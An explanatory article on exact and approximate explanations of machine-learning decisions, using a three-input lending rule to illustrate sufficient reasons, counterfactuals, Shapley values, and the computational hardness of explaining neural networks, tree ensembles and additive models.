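# Sensitivity analysis and approximate explanations when a model's decisions cannot be explained exactly

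## What an exact explanation of a decision is, and what replaces it

Banks, insurers and public agencies use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has derived from past data, and it can be too complex for anyone to read. People still ask why it produced a particular decision. An exact explanation states why the model gave its output and is true of the model in every case the explanation covers. An approximate explanation may be wrong for some inputs, or wrong by some amount.

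Anyone can work out an exact explanation of a small model's decision on paper, and a computer can do it for some larger models. Often an exact explanation is impractical because the computation is too large, the model's owner doesn't allow inspection, or the explanation would be too long for a person to use. Firms and their supervisors then use approximations, mainly sensitivity analysis, counterfactual explanations and feature attribution. The easiest way to see what these methods leave out is to compare them with an exact explanation of a small model.

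### Models, decisions and queries

Formally, a model is a function that takes a list of inputs, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns an output. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) simplify this by making every input and the output a yes or a no. A decision is the function's output for one list of inputs. A query is one run of the model on a chosen list of inputs. (Complexity theorists also use "query" for the question an explanation answers.) Someone who cannot see inside a model may still be able to query it, which is all that many approximate methods require.

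An exact explanation is true of the model, but the model may be wrong about the world. If a lender's model refuses everyone with late payments, then late payments determined the refusal, whether or not late payers default more often. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list mistaking a model's use of an input for a causal effect as one of the major sources of misreading in high-stakes work.

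An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a population. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that engineers and environmental modellers made this distinction long before machine learning researchers did. A local analysis examines a single point and holds the remaining inputs constant, so it cannot show how the model behaves overall.

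### The questions, and who asks them

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets software reject papers. When an author demands a reason, the editor can give three replies, each answering a different question about the rejection. The first is that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The second is that the paper ran over ten pages in a font smaller than 11 point, and the system rejects any such paper regardless of what else is in it. The third is that the journal accepts only one in twenty of the papers that cite nothing it has published.

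The editor's first reply says what would have changed the decision. The second gives a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. The third relaxes this requirement by giving a proportion, so the facts need not settle every case. People also ask how much each input counted and how the model behaves in general. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) turn most of these questions into precise problems. They measure how much an input counted by its Shapley value, which averages the input's effect over all the orders in which inputs can be revealed. Their only global question is whether an input is redundant, meaning that changing it never alters the output.

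Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A refused applicant wants to know about one case, and usually what to do next. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) therefore match local explanations to customers and global ones to developers, regulators and validators, who test a firm's model independently of the people who built it. Jung and Bracke (2019), then at the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, distinguish more kinds of request. A bank manager may want to know the main drivers across thousands of cases, and how a new model differs from the simpler one it replaced. Managers and regulators may also ask how the model works internally, or how it would treat data unlike any it has been given before. Jung and Bracke consider the question about unfamiliar data the hardest to answer.

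Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* that, for government decisions, individuals and courts must be able to understand the reasons, repeat the decision to test it for errors, and weigh the system against the rights it affects. Repeating a decision requires querying the model, so a court with a written reason but no access to the model has only part of what it needs. What firms and agencies are legally required to hand over varies by country.

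### A lender with three inputs

Take a lender whose model looks at three facts. It approves an application when

payment record is clean AND (income is steady OR debt is low).

Three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible kinds of applicant, and the lender approves three of them. It refuses anyone with late payments, or with both unsteady income and high debt. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a function of the same form as its running example.

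| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | late | late | clean |
| Income | steady | unsteady | steady |
| Debt | high | high | low |
| Decision | refusal | refusal | approval |
| Sufficient reasons, with nothing to spare | late payments | late payments; or unsteady income with high debt | clean record with steady income; or clean record with low debt |
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | one: clean record | two: clean record, plus steady income or low debt | one: late payments |

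A set of inputs *S* is a sufficient reason for the decision *f*(*x*) if *f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>rest</sub>) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*. We can check this by hand by fixing the values in *S* and trying every combination of the others. If the record shows late payments, income and debt can still combine in four ways, and the lender refuses all four. A late payment record alone is therefore a sufficient reason for each refusal. Applicant 2 has a second sufficient reason, unsteady income together with high debt. The lender refuses anyone with both, even if their payment record is clean, but neither is enough alone.

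That second reason affects how the lender may word its letter. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) allows the word "because" only where a decision has a single sufficient reason. The lender can therefore tell applicant 1 that it refused because of late payments. The same sentence would mislead applicant 2, even though late payments are a sufficient reason for that refusal too. Applicant 2 could clear the arrears, wait for a clean record, apply again and still be refused. The exact statement for applicant 2 is "late payments, or unsteady income together with high debt", which Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason.

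Reversing a decision requires changing at least one fact in every sufficient reason behind it, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the outcome. Applicant 1 has one reason, so one change is enough. Applicant 2 has two reasons with no fact in common, so no single change can reverse the decision. Applicant 3 also has two, but both include the clean record, so one late payment on record would reverse the approval. Ignatiev and colleagues state the general rule that the minimal changes are exactly the minimal sets of facts that include at least one from each minimal sufficient reason. The same relation holds with changes and reasons swapped, so a complete list of one is enough to derive the other.

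The question of how much each input counted has an exact answer only once someone chooses a comparison. One option is to flip a single input and measure how often the decision changes. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, flipping the payment record reverses the decision in three quarters of cases, and flipping income or debt reverses it in one quarter each, so none of the inputs is redundant. But applicant 1's income made no difference, because a late record brings refusal at any income. Both results are exact, but the first is global and the second is local, so a validator who gave applicant 1 the global figure would not be explaining that applicant's refusal. The global figure also depends on the assumption that all eight kinds are equally common. Among real borrowers, steady income and low debt may well occur together, which would change the proportions.

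### Three fallbacks

All of that took eight queries. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows. Good algorithms can often avoid listing them all, but for many kinds of model the worst cases remain infeasible to compute. Sometimes the obstacle is commercial. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the two UK authorities in which half the respondents only partially understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

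An exact explanation can also be too long to use. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that a printout of every weight and activation in a neural network (the numbers that determine its output) would be faithful to the decision process but no use to anyone. Darwiche and Hirth note that a decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

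Jung and Bracke go further and conclude that any account of how a machine-learning model works can only be an approximation. That is too strong as a universal claim, since a model learned from data can turn out as simple as the lender's rule. But for the kind of model they had in mind, trained on six million UK mortgages, a bank that wants an account of the whole model can reasonably expect only an approximation.

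When a model's decision cannot be explained exactly, analysts mostly use three methods. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an analyst changes the inputs. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, ideally the one closest to the original, for which the model would have decided differently. Feature attribution gives each input a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the output.

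These categories overlap. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that the other two are forms of sensitivity analysis, since both describe how inputs influence outputs. A counterfactual is also only partly approximate. Querying the model once confirms that the changed applicant would get a different decision, but a smaller change might have the same effect.

### What an approximation can get wrong

The simplest error is misjudging the size of an effect. Suppose an analyst who does not know the lender's rule tests ten random applicants to estimate how often the payment record matters. The true figure is three quarters, but the analyst might find six reversals, or nine. Testing more applicants brings the estimate closer, and the analyst can use ordinary statistics to calculate roughly how close.

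An approximation can also be wrong about which cases it covers. "A clean record secures approval" holds for three of the four kinds of applicant with a clean record, but fails for the one with unsteady income and high debt. An analyst who tests the claim on ten random applicants with clean records has about a 6 per cent chance of missing the exception. If the exception were one combination in a thousand, ten tests would miss it 99 per cent of the time, and a thousand would still miss it more than a third of the time.

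This happens with real models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares provably sufficient reasons for neural networks' predictions with those from Anchors and SIS, two widely used methods that judge sufficiency by sampling. The sampling methods were faster, but at most 25 per cent of their explanations were truly sufficient. Sheh and Monteath note more generally that when an explanation comes from outside the decision process, nobody can know where or how far it departs from the model without probing.

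Averages create the same problem on a larger scale. Jung and Bracke averaged thousands of individual explanations to get their general picture of mortgage risk. The working paper behind it, Bracke, Datta and colleagues' *Machine learning explainability in finance* (2019), reports that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, and so sorts them into clusters. A list of drivers that is right for the whole loan book can therefore be wrong for a particular borrower's group.

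The remaining error is asking the wrong question, which can happen even when the arithmetic is correct. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model with two yes-or-no inputs. When the first input is on, the output is always 1. When it is off, the output is 1.5 if the second input is on and −0.5 if it is off. If both inputs are on, the first alone fixes the output and the second is irrelevant. SHAP, the common software family for Shapley values, scores each input by how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over the orders in which the inputs can be revealed. The expected output starts at 0.75, the average over all four cases. Revealing the first input before the second raises it by 0.25, to 1. Revealing the first input after the second lowers it by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the input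 that determines the output scores 0, while the irrelevant one scores 0.25.

Létoffé and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the score. A defender could reply that the score correctly measures the average change in a prediction as facts are added, and the example supports that. The harm comes when someone reads the score as the reason for the decision. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, also place the weakness in how the numbers are interpreted. A counterfactual answers a clear question, what would need to change to get a different prediction, though only for one case. Attribution methods are all meant to show which inputs were important, yet they often disagree sharply about the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Extra queries will make each method's numbers more stable, but they won't show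 which method, if any, answers the applicant's question.

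## When an exact explanation cannot be computed

Since approximations can go wrong in these ways, an analyst should first check whether an exact explanation is out of reach. The analyst may lack access to the model, the explanation may be too long, or it may take too much computation. These obstacles need different solutions. A faster computer, for example, won't help if the explanation is too long or the vendor won't give access to the model.

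### A test for each obstacle

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are generally feasible only when an algorithm can exploit the model's structure, and that analysts without access to that structure rely on estimates. An analyst has access if they can obtain the model's weights, trees or rules, but not if they can only send it queries.

Sufficient reasons can be impractical to confirm by querying a model. Suppose a vendor's model takes 50 yes-or-no inputs, and an analyst suspects that ten of them are a sufficient reason for a decision, meaning that they fix it whatever the other 40 are. A single query can refute this if it happens to use a combination of the other 40 that reverses the decision. Confirming it requires testing every combination, because any untested one might be the exception, and that would take about 35 years at a thousand queries a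 second.

An analyst can still answer some questions about a closed model exactly. There are 20,875 ways to change at most three of 50 yes-or-no inputs, and at the same speed the analyst can try them all in 21 seconds. If none reverses the decision, then reversing it requires changing at least four inputs.

An exact explanation is too long when even the shortest one contains more facts than its reader could use. For example, a model that approves anyone who meets at least 51 of 101 conditions is very easy to compute, but the smallest sufficient reason for any approval lists 51 conditions. The model's owner could state the rule instead, but most models have no rule that short. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes the problem as worse for global reasons. A global reason is a set of inputs that fixes every decision a model makes, so it must include every input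 that ever matters, which is often nearly all of them.

The inputs to count are those in the smallest reason. Analysts often look for a reason by starting with all the inputs and dropping them one at a time, putting back any whose removal lets the decision change. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, point out that the result can depend strongly on the order. For applicant 2 of the three-input lender, dropping the payment record first leaves "unsteady income and high debt", while dropping income first leaves only "late payments". With a hundred inputs the difference in length could be much larger, so finding a long reason this way doesn't prove that no short one exists.

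To check whether an exact explanation can be computed, the analyst starts with the kind of model and the kind of question, because theorists have worked out which combinations have fast algorithms. If the combination is hard, the analyst should still run an exact solver with a time limit, because "hard" describes the worst models of that kind and the one at hand may be easier.

### What "hard" means

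Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps for *n* inputs needs a million steps, while trying every combination of the inputs takes about 10³⁰.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. "Could changing at most four facts reverse this refusal?" is in NP, because one query checks any proposed change. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a no. "Do these facts fix the decision?" is in coNP, because one counterexample shows that the answer is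 no.

The question "Is there a set of at most five facts that fixes the decision?" combines two problems, finding a set and checking it. Even if someone proposes the right set, checking it means ruling out every counterexample. This puts the question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues describe this level as the problems that would be in NP if a computer had an instant solver for NP problems.

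#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems, such as counting how many possible applicants with high debt a lender would approve. Exact Shapley values are averages over combinations of inputs, so they often involve this kind of counting. Theorists believe that NP problems can be harder than polynomial ones, that the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is harder again, and that #P is harder still. Nobody has proved this, but the hardness results for explanations all depend on it.

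### Why explaining a neural network is hard

Barceló and colleagues prove that explaining neural networks is computationally hard by showing that anyone who could do it quickly could also quickly decide whether a formula made of AND, OR and NOT is true for every combination of values for its variables. A formula that is always true is called a tautology, and recognising one is coNP-complete.

The proof begins by turning the formula into a network. A common type of artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result or 0, whichever is larger. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a few such neurons can reproduce each logical operation:

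- NOT *x* is max(0, 1 − *x*).
- *x* AND *y* is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1).
- *x* OR *y* is NOT (NOT *x* AND NOT *y*), which takes four neurons.

The lender's three-input rule needs five of these neurons, four for "income is steady OR debt is low" and one to combine that with the clean record. A few more neurons pass values between layers. The conversion is quick for a formula of any length.

The next step is to run the network once with every input set to 0. If the output is 0, the formula is false for those inputs, so it isn't a tautology and the procedure ends.

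If the output is 1, we can tell whether the formula is a tautology from the size of the smallest sufficient reason for that output. If the formula is a tautology, the network outputs 1 whatever the inputs are, so the smallest sufficient reason is the empty set. Otherwise, some combination of inputs gives 0, so any sufficient reason must fix at least one input.

A fast way to find smallest sufficient reasons would also solve satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of values to a formula's variables makes it true. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not a tautology. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so every problem in NP could also be solved quickly.

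That argument only uses the empty set. To show that the general problem reaches the second level, Barceló and colleagues start from formulas that are true when any one of several bundles of facts holds. The hard question is whether some *k* facts from one particular bundle guarantee that the formula is true. A network built directly from the formula might have a short sufficient reason that uses facts from outside the bundle, which would not answer this question. They therefore make *k* + 1 copies of each outside fact and require the formula to hold for every set of copies. A reason with only *k* facts includes none from at least one of these sets, so for that set the facts from the bundle must guarantee the formula on their own.

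Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is hard for a similar reason. The vertex cover problem, which is also NP-complete, can be described as choosing the fewest junctions in a town so that every street has a chosen junction on at least one end. A network can be built with one input per junction that outputs 1 when every street is covered. If no junctions are chosen at the start, finding the smallest change that reverses the output solves the vertex cover problem. Settling for a nearly smallest change may not help either. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such changes are hard even to approximate.

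### Results by model and question

Barceló and colleagues compared neural networks with linear models and decision trees. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, worked out how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan and colleagues) covers models that compute a separate score for each input and add the scores. The Shapley results in the table assume that the inputs are statistically independent.

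| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change | Exact Shapley values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for a summed score; #P-hard for a logistic regression's probability | Barceló and colleagues; for Shapley values, Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | Barceló and colleagues; for Shapley values, Van den Broeck and colleagues |
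| Tree ensemble | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial for a summed score; #P-hard if the trees vote | Bassan and colleagues on ensembles; for summed scores, Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Additive model, each input with a short fixed list of values | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for the score; #P-complete for a yes-or-no decision | Bassan and colleagues on additive models |
| Additive model with neural-network or tree components, inputs on a continuous scale | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete | Bassan and colleagues on additive models |
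| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-hard with the common sigmoid neurons | Barceló and colleagues; for Shapley values, Van den Broeck and colleagues |

### Readable models that are hard to explain

People call decision trees interpretable because anyone can follow the path from the first split to the decision. The facts on that path are always a sufficient reason, but a shorter reason may use facts that aren't on it. Suppose the three-input lender's tree splits first on income and then, for applicants with unsteady income, on debt. Applicant 2's path is "unsteady income, high debt", and neither fact is redundant. Yet "late payments", which isn't on the path, also guarantees the refusal by itself. Removing redundant facts from a path is fast, but finding the smallest reason in the whole tree is NP-complete.

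*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that some explanations are harder to compute for sets of if-then rules than for decision trees, even though rule sets look simpler. For a tree, an algorithm can quickly find the smallest change to the inputs that alters the decision. For a rule set, an analyst can try every small change, but the number of tries multiplies with each additional input changed. With 50 inputs, it rises from about 21,000 when up to three inputs change to 18 million when up to six do. The paper's results make it unlikely that any algorithm for rule sets can avoid this kind of growth.

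Exact Shapley values for logistic regression, one of the simplest and most widely used models, can be easy or hard to compute depending on the output scale. The model adds up weighted inputs to get a score in log-odds, then converts the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley value for the log-odds is its weight times the difference between the loan applicant's value and the average. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values for the probability is #P-hard, even if every combination of inputs is equally likely. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds that exact computation is also possible for odds. A lender can therefore get exact figures by using log-odds or odds, but these don't show an applicant how many percentage points late payments added to the estimated risk of default.

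Simple models quickly become hard to explain when combined. Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is NP-complete even for an ensemble of two linear models. One model can test whether a sum is at least a target, and the other whether it is at most the target. If both tests must pass, finding the change requires determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly the target, which is another classic NP-complete problem.

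Using fewer trees can remove the difficulty, but shrinking the component models doesn't. For a fixed number of trees, computing the smallest change or exact Shapley values takes polynomial time, and the number of steps grows roughly as *m*<sup>*k*</sup> for *k* trees with *m* leaves each. Three trees with 20 leaves each give 8,000 combinations of leaves, while ten such trees give about ten trillion. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones to anyone who will need exact explanations.

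Additive models are easier to explain because an analyst can examine one input at a time. Suppose an applicant's score clears the threshold by five points, and changes to income, debt and length of credit history could lower it by at most four, three and one points respectively. If income is fixed, the score can drop by at most four points from changes to debt and credit history, which can't reverse the approval, so income alone is a sufficient reason. In general, fixing the inputs with the largest possible losses first gives the smallest reason.

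The method is fast if the analyst can easily find each input's largest loss, as with a short list of values or a simple smooth curve. Finding the lowest score is hard when a neural network scores an input measured on a continuous scale, so Bassan and colleagues suggest sorting such inputs into a limited number of bands. For inputs that already have a short list of values, rounding the model's weights can also make it feasible to compute exact Shapley values for yes-or-no decisions.

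Purely additive models ignore interactions, such as high debt mattering more when income is unsteady. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing even a small, fixed number of inputs to interact within each component can bring the problem of finding the smallest sufficient reason back to the second level. The problem becomes tractable again if few interactions overlap, or if the analyst accepts a stricter definition of sufficiency, which can make reasons longer.

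Decisions can be easier to explain for a whole population than for one person. In their work on unified explanations, Bassan and colleagues consider reasons, which are sets of inputs that fix decisions with a chosen probability. If the population is a fixed list of records, an analyst can quickly find a global reason from which no input can be removed, even for a neural network. The analyst can do this by dropping inputs one at a time, because adding an input never lowers the average probability over the list. For a single record, adding an input can lower the probability, and finding such a reason is NP-hard.

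### Exact Shapley values for tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are complex models for which exact Shapley values are often practical, but this depends on the definition. A Shapley calculation reveals inputs one at a time, so something must stand in for those still hidden. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three choices:

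- Baseline SHAP uses the values of one reference case.
- Interventional SHAP draws values from the population, ignoring what the calculation has already revealed.
- Conditional SHAP draws values only from cases that match the revealed inputs.

Suppose most applicants with steady income also have low debt. When the calculation holds income at "steady" and fills in debt, conditional SHAP mostly uses low debt values, while interventional SHAP draws debt values from all applicants, whatever their income.

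Marzouk and colleagues show that baseline and interventional SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for an ensemble that adds up its trees' scores, whether the inputs are independent or drawn from a real data set. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so an algorithm can handle each tree separately. Conditional SHAP on a real data set is NP-hard even for a single tree. If the trees vote instead of adding scores, all three versions of SHAP are hard to compute.

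Van den Broeck and colleagues show that when inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. A case's Shapley values add up to its output minus the average, so anyone who can compute them can also compute the average. Conversely, computing the average repeatedly with shifted input probabilities and then solving a set of linear equations yields the Shapley values. The average is easy to compute for a tree, because the probability of reaching each leaf is a product of probabilities along its path. This equivalence does not hold when inputs are correlated, and conditional SHAP can then be NP-hard even for a model that simply outputs one of its inputs.

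TreeSHAP is the usual program for trees. Sarpong and Commey report that its running time is proportional to *TLD*², for *T* trees with *L* leaves and depth *D*. An ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth six needs about 1.2 million basic steps per case, which is little work for a modern computer. TreeSHAP can compute either interventional values or a variant that takes its averages from the trees' own splits, and the two differ when inputs are correlated. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that no change to TreeSHAP could make it compute true conditional values from a data set in polynomial time. A bank that calls its TreeSHAP figures exact should therefore state which definition it used.

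The figures are also exact only for the score. If the bank refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off, finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### What exact solvers can handle

These results don't rule out a quick answer for a particular model. The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and a network trained on loan records may be much more regular. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, likewise note that #P-hardness leaves open whether exact Shapley values are sometimes feasible in practice.

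For tree ensembles, researchers translate the model and the question into logical or numerical constraints and give them to general-purpose solvers. For neural networks, they use verifiers, which are programs that prove limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues report that the number of verifier calls needed to explain a purely additive network grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while a general network can need exponentially many. On nine benchmarks, their methods for models with interactions produced significantly smaller explanations than standard algorithms, often in less time, and the models were much more accurate than purely additive ones.

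Boetius and colleagues use verification to compute exact Shapley values for general neural networks. To find an input's Shapley value, their algorithm groups the possible sets of inputs revealed before it, rather than visiting each set. For each group, it proves an upper and a lower limit on how much revealing the input changes the expected output. If the limits are too far apart, it splits a group by whether its sets include some other input, and calculates new limits.

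When the first split gives two groups, they always count equally in the Shapley average. If the change lies between 0.1 and 0.3 in one group and is exactly 0.2 in the other, the Shapley value is between 0.15 and 0.25. Further splitting narrows the range until it reaches the exact value. For a linear model, the algorithm can finish before the first split. Many neural networks are made up of linear pieces, so the algorithm can also finish early when a few splits isolate those pieces. In the worst case, the number of groups still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

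Boetius and colleagues report handling search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could. Because the number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input, a thousandfold increase allows only about ten more inputs. The researchers call their work a first step, and for now exact Shapley values are much more practical for an ensemble of hundreds of trees than for a neural network with many inputs.

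An analyst who runs out of time still has proven limits on each Shapley value. If the lower limit for late payments is above the upper limit for income, late payments have the larger Shapley value, even though neither exact value is known.

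## Explanations that claim less but can be proved

When an analyst cannot find an exact explanation, they can sometimes prove a weaker one. "A clean record secures approval" is false for the three-input lender, which refuses applicants with a clean record if they have unsteady income and high debt. Adding "with probability 0.75" makes the statement true, assuming that the four combinations of income and debt are equally common. Without that addition, the statement is still true for everyone who differs from applicant 3 (clean record, steady income, low debt) in at most one fact. An analyst who can only query the lender can test a random sample of applicants with clean records and state, with 95 per cent confidence, roughly what share it approves.

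### Reasons that hold with a stated probability

A set of inputs *S* is a probabilistic sufficient reason at level *δ* if

P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub> ) ≥ *δ*,

where *z* is a case drawn at random from some population. In other words, among cases that share the facts in *S*, at least a proportion *δ* get the same decision as *x*.

These reasons can be much shorter than strict ones. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a loan approval whose strict reason might contain six facts about the applicant, including citizenship and time in the current job. Two facts, an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30 per cent of income, might be enough for approval with probability 0.98. The model would still refuse 2 per cent of applicants who share those two facts, and the short reason doesn't explain those refusals.

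Finding a short probabilistic reason is at least as hard as finding a strict one. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove that the problem is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that combines searching with counting. An analyst has to search through sets of inputs and, for each set, count how many combinations of the other inputs preserve the decision.

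Sampling can replace the counting. Suppose the analyst wants to accept sets that reach the level *δ* and reject sets that miss it by more than 0.1, and will take either answer for sets in between. Then 220 random queries per set give the right answer at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer quickly makes errors rare.

Finding a short reason remains hard. Listing all *d* inputs always gives a valid reason, at most *d* times longer than the shortest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor, such as *d*<sup>0.99</sup>.

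The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in the choice of which inputs to fix. It uses a model that outputs 1 if a formula is true or if every input on a long extra list is on, and the decision to be explained is one where all the inputs are on. Each variable in the formula is replaced by several copies and is true only if all of them are on. Fixing the copies therefore makes the variable true, while setting them at random almost certainly makes it false. If some assignment satisfies the formula, fixing the copies of its true variables gives a short reason. Otherwise the analyst has to fix nearly the whole extra list. An algorithm that could reliably tell these two situations apart would therefore solve satisfiability.

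*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that, even for a single decision tree, it is hard to find a probabilistic reason from which no facts can be removed, although this is easy for strict reasons. It is hard because adding a fact can lower the probability of the decision. Suppose an approved applicant has a clean record, unsteady income and low debt. The clean record alone gives approval a probability of 0.75, but adding the unsteady income lowers this to 0.5, because approval then depends entirely on debt. An analyst who removes facts one at a time can therefore get stuck at a set where removing any one fact lowers the probability too far, even though removing several together would keep it high enough.

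The problem becomes tractable if no subtree shares more than a fixed number of inputs with the rest of the tree. Finding a reason with no unnecessary inputs is also tractable if the tree is monotone, meaning that raising any one input can only push the decision in one direction. For additive models, Bassan and colleagues show that computing the probability for a given set of inputs is #P-complete in general, but feasible when each input can take only a few values and the weights are coarse.

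The main drawback of a probabilistic reason is that it depends on how common each kind of applicant is, while a strict reason holds regardless. Under the same lending rule, a clean record secures approval with probability 0.6 if 40 per cent of applicants with clean records have both unsteady income and high debt, but with probability 0.98 if only 2 per cent do. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is rarely true of people.

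Alternatively, the analyst can use a fixed set of real records, an option Bassan and colleagues consider in their work on unified explanations. This preserves the correlations between inputs. The analyst finds the records that match the facts in the reason and counts how many received each decision. But the number of matching records falls quickly as the reason gets longer, and four approvals out of four matches are weak evidence about the next applicant.

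### Reasons that hold near one case

Limiting an explanation to inputs within a set distance of the case keeps it certain, but it then covers fewer inputs. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) uses a definition in which a set of features *S* is a sufficient reason within distance *ε* of a case if the model makes the same decision for every input that is within *ε* of the case and matches it on *S*. For numerical features, the distance is often the largest change in any one feature.

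Neural-network verifiers can check such reasons because they already search for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter a network's output. The analyst holds the inputs in *S* fixed, lets the others vary by up to *ε*, and uses the verifier to check whether the output can change.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, demonstrate the procedure on a network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer records. They start with every input fixed and try to free them one at a time. The verifier proves that inputs 1 to 5 can all move together without changing the prediction. It finds a counterexample when input 6 joins them, so input 6 stays fixed. Input 8 can also be freed, but the verifier runs out of time on inputs 7 and 9, so they stay fixed too. The resulting reason is inputs 6, 7 and 9. It is valid, because a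 timeout can make a reason longer than necessary but cannot make it false. Only input 6 has a counterexample to show that it belongs in the reason.

De Palma and colleagues also propose a version that marks input 7 as unknown and lets it vary in later tests. The verifier then finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9. The resulting reason has four inputs instead of three, but it separates the three with counterexamples from the one that remains undecided.

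The scaling test used images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The table's figures for the two larger networks come from the version with unknowns and are averages over only ten and three images, respectively.

| Neurons in the network | Distance, as a share of the brightness range | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
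| up to 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

On the largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit and seven hours per colour photograph. The verifier found no counterexamples in that time, so it had not confirmed that any pixel in the resulting explanations was necessary.

Freeing many inputs at once would save time, but testing each input separately can't show that the decision would stay the same. Applicant 3 would still be approved with unsteady income, or with high debt, but not with both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a linear bound on how far each input could push the network towards a different answer. It frees inputs together as long as their worst cases add up to less than the network's margin. This is the same arithmetic that finds reasons for an additive model, applied to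 a bound on the network.

On one traffic-sign network, the program found reasons averaging 322 inputs in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, the leading earlier method, averaged 338 inputs in 185 seconds. When the bounds are loose, however, the program keeps inputs that an exact verifier would free. On a digit network, an exact verifier shortened the program's reasons from 122 inputs to 114 but increased the time from about 6 seconds to 34. On another of the four networks tested, the program's reasons were longer than those from VeriX+.

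A loan model with 50 inputs needs far fewer tests than a model that takes 784-pixel images, so a lender might get answers sooner. This is a guess, because De Palma and colleagues ran their timed experiments only on images and used larger networks whose training had made them easier to verify. A lender's network may not have been trained that way.

The analyst also has to choose the distance *ε*, and a firm that wants short explanations has a reason to choose a small one. If no change within *ε* alters the decision, the empty set is a sufficient reason and the explanation contains no facts. The choice of units matters too, because a change of 0.1 might mean a few thousand pounds of income, but missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

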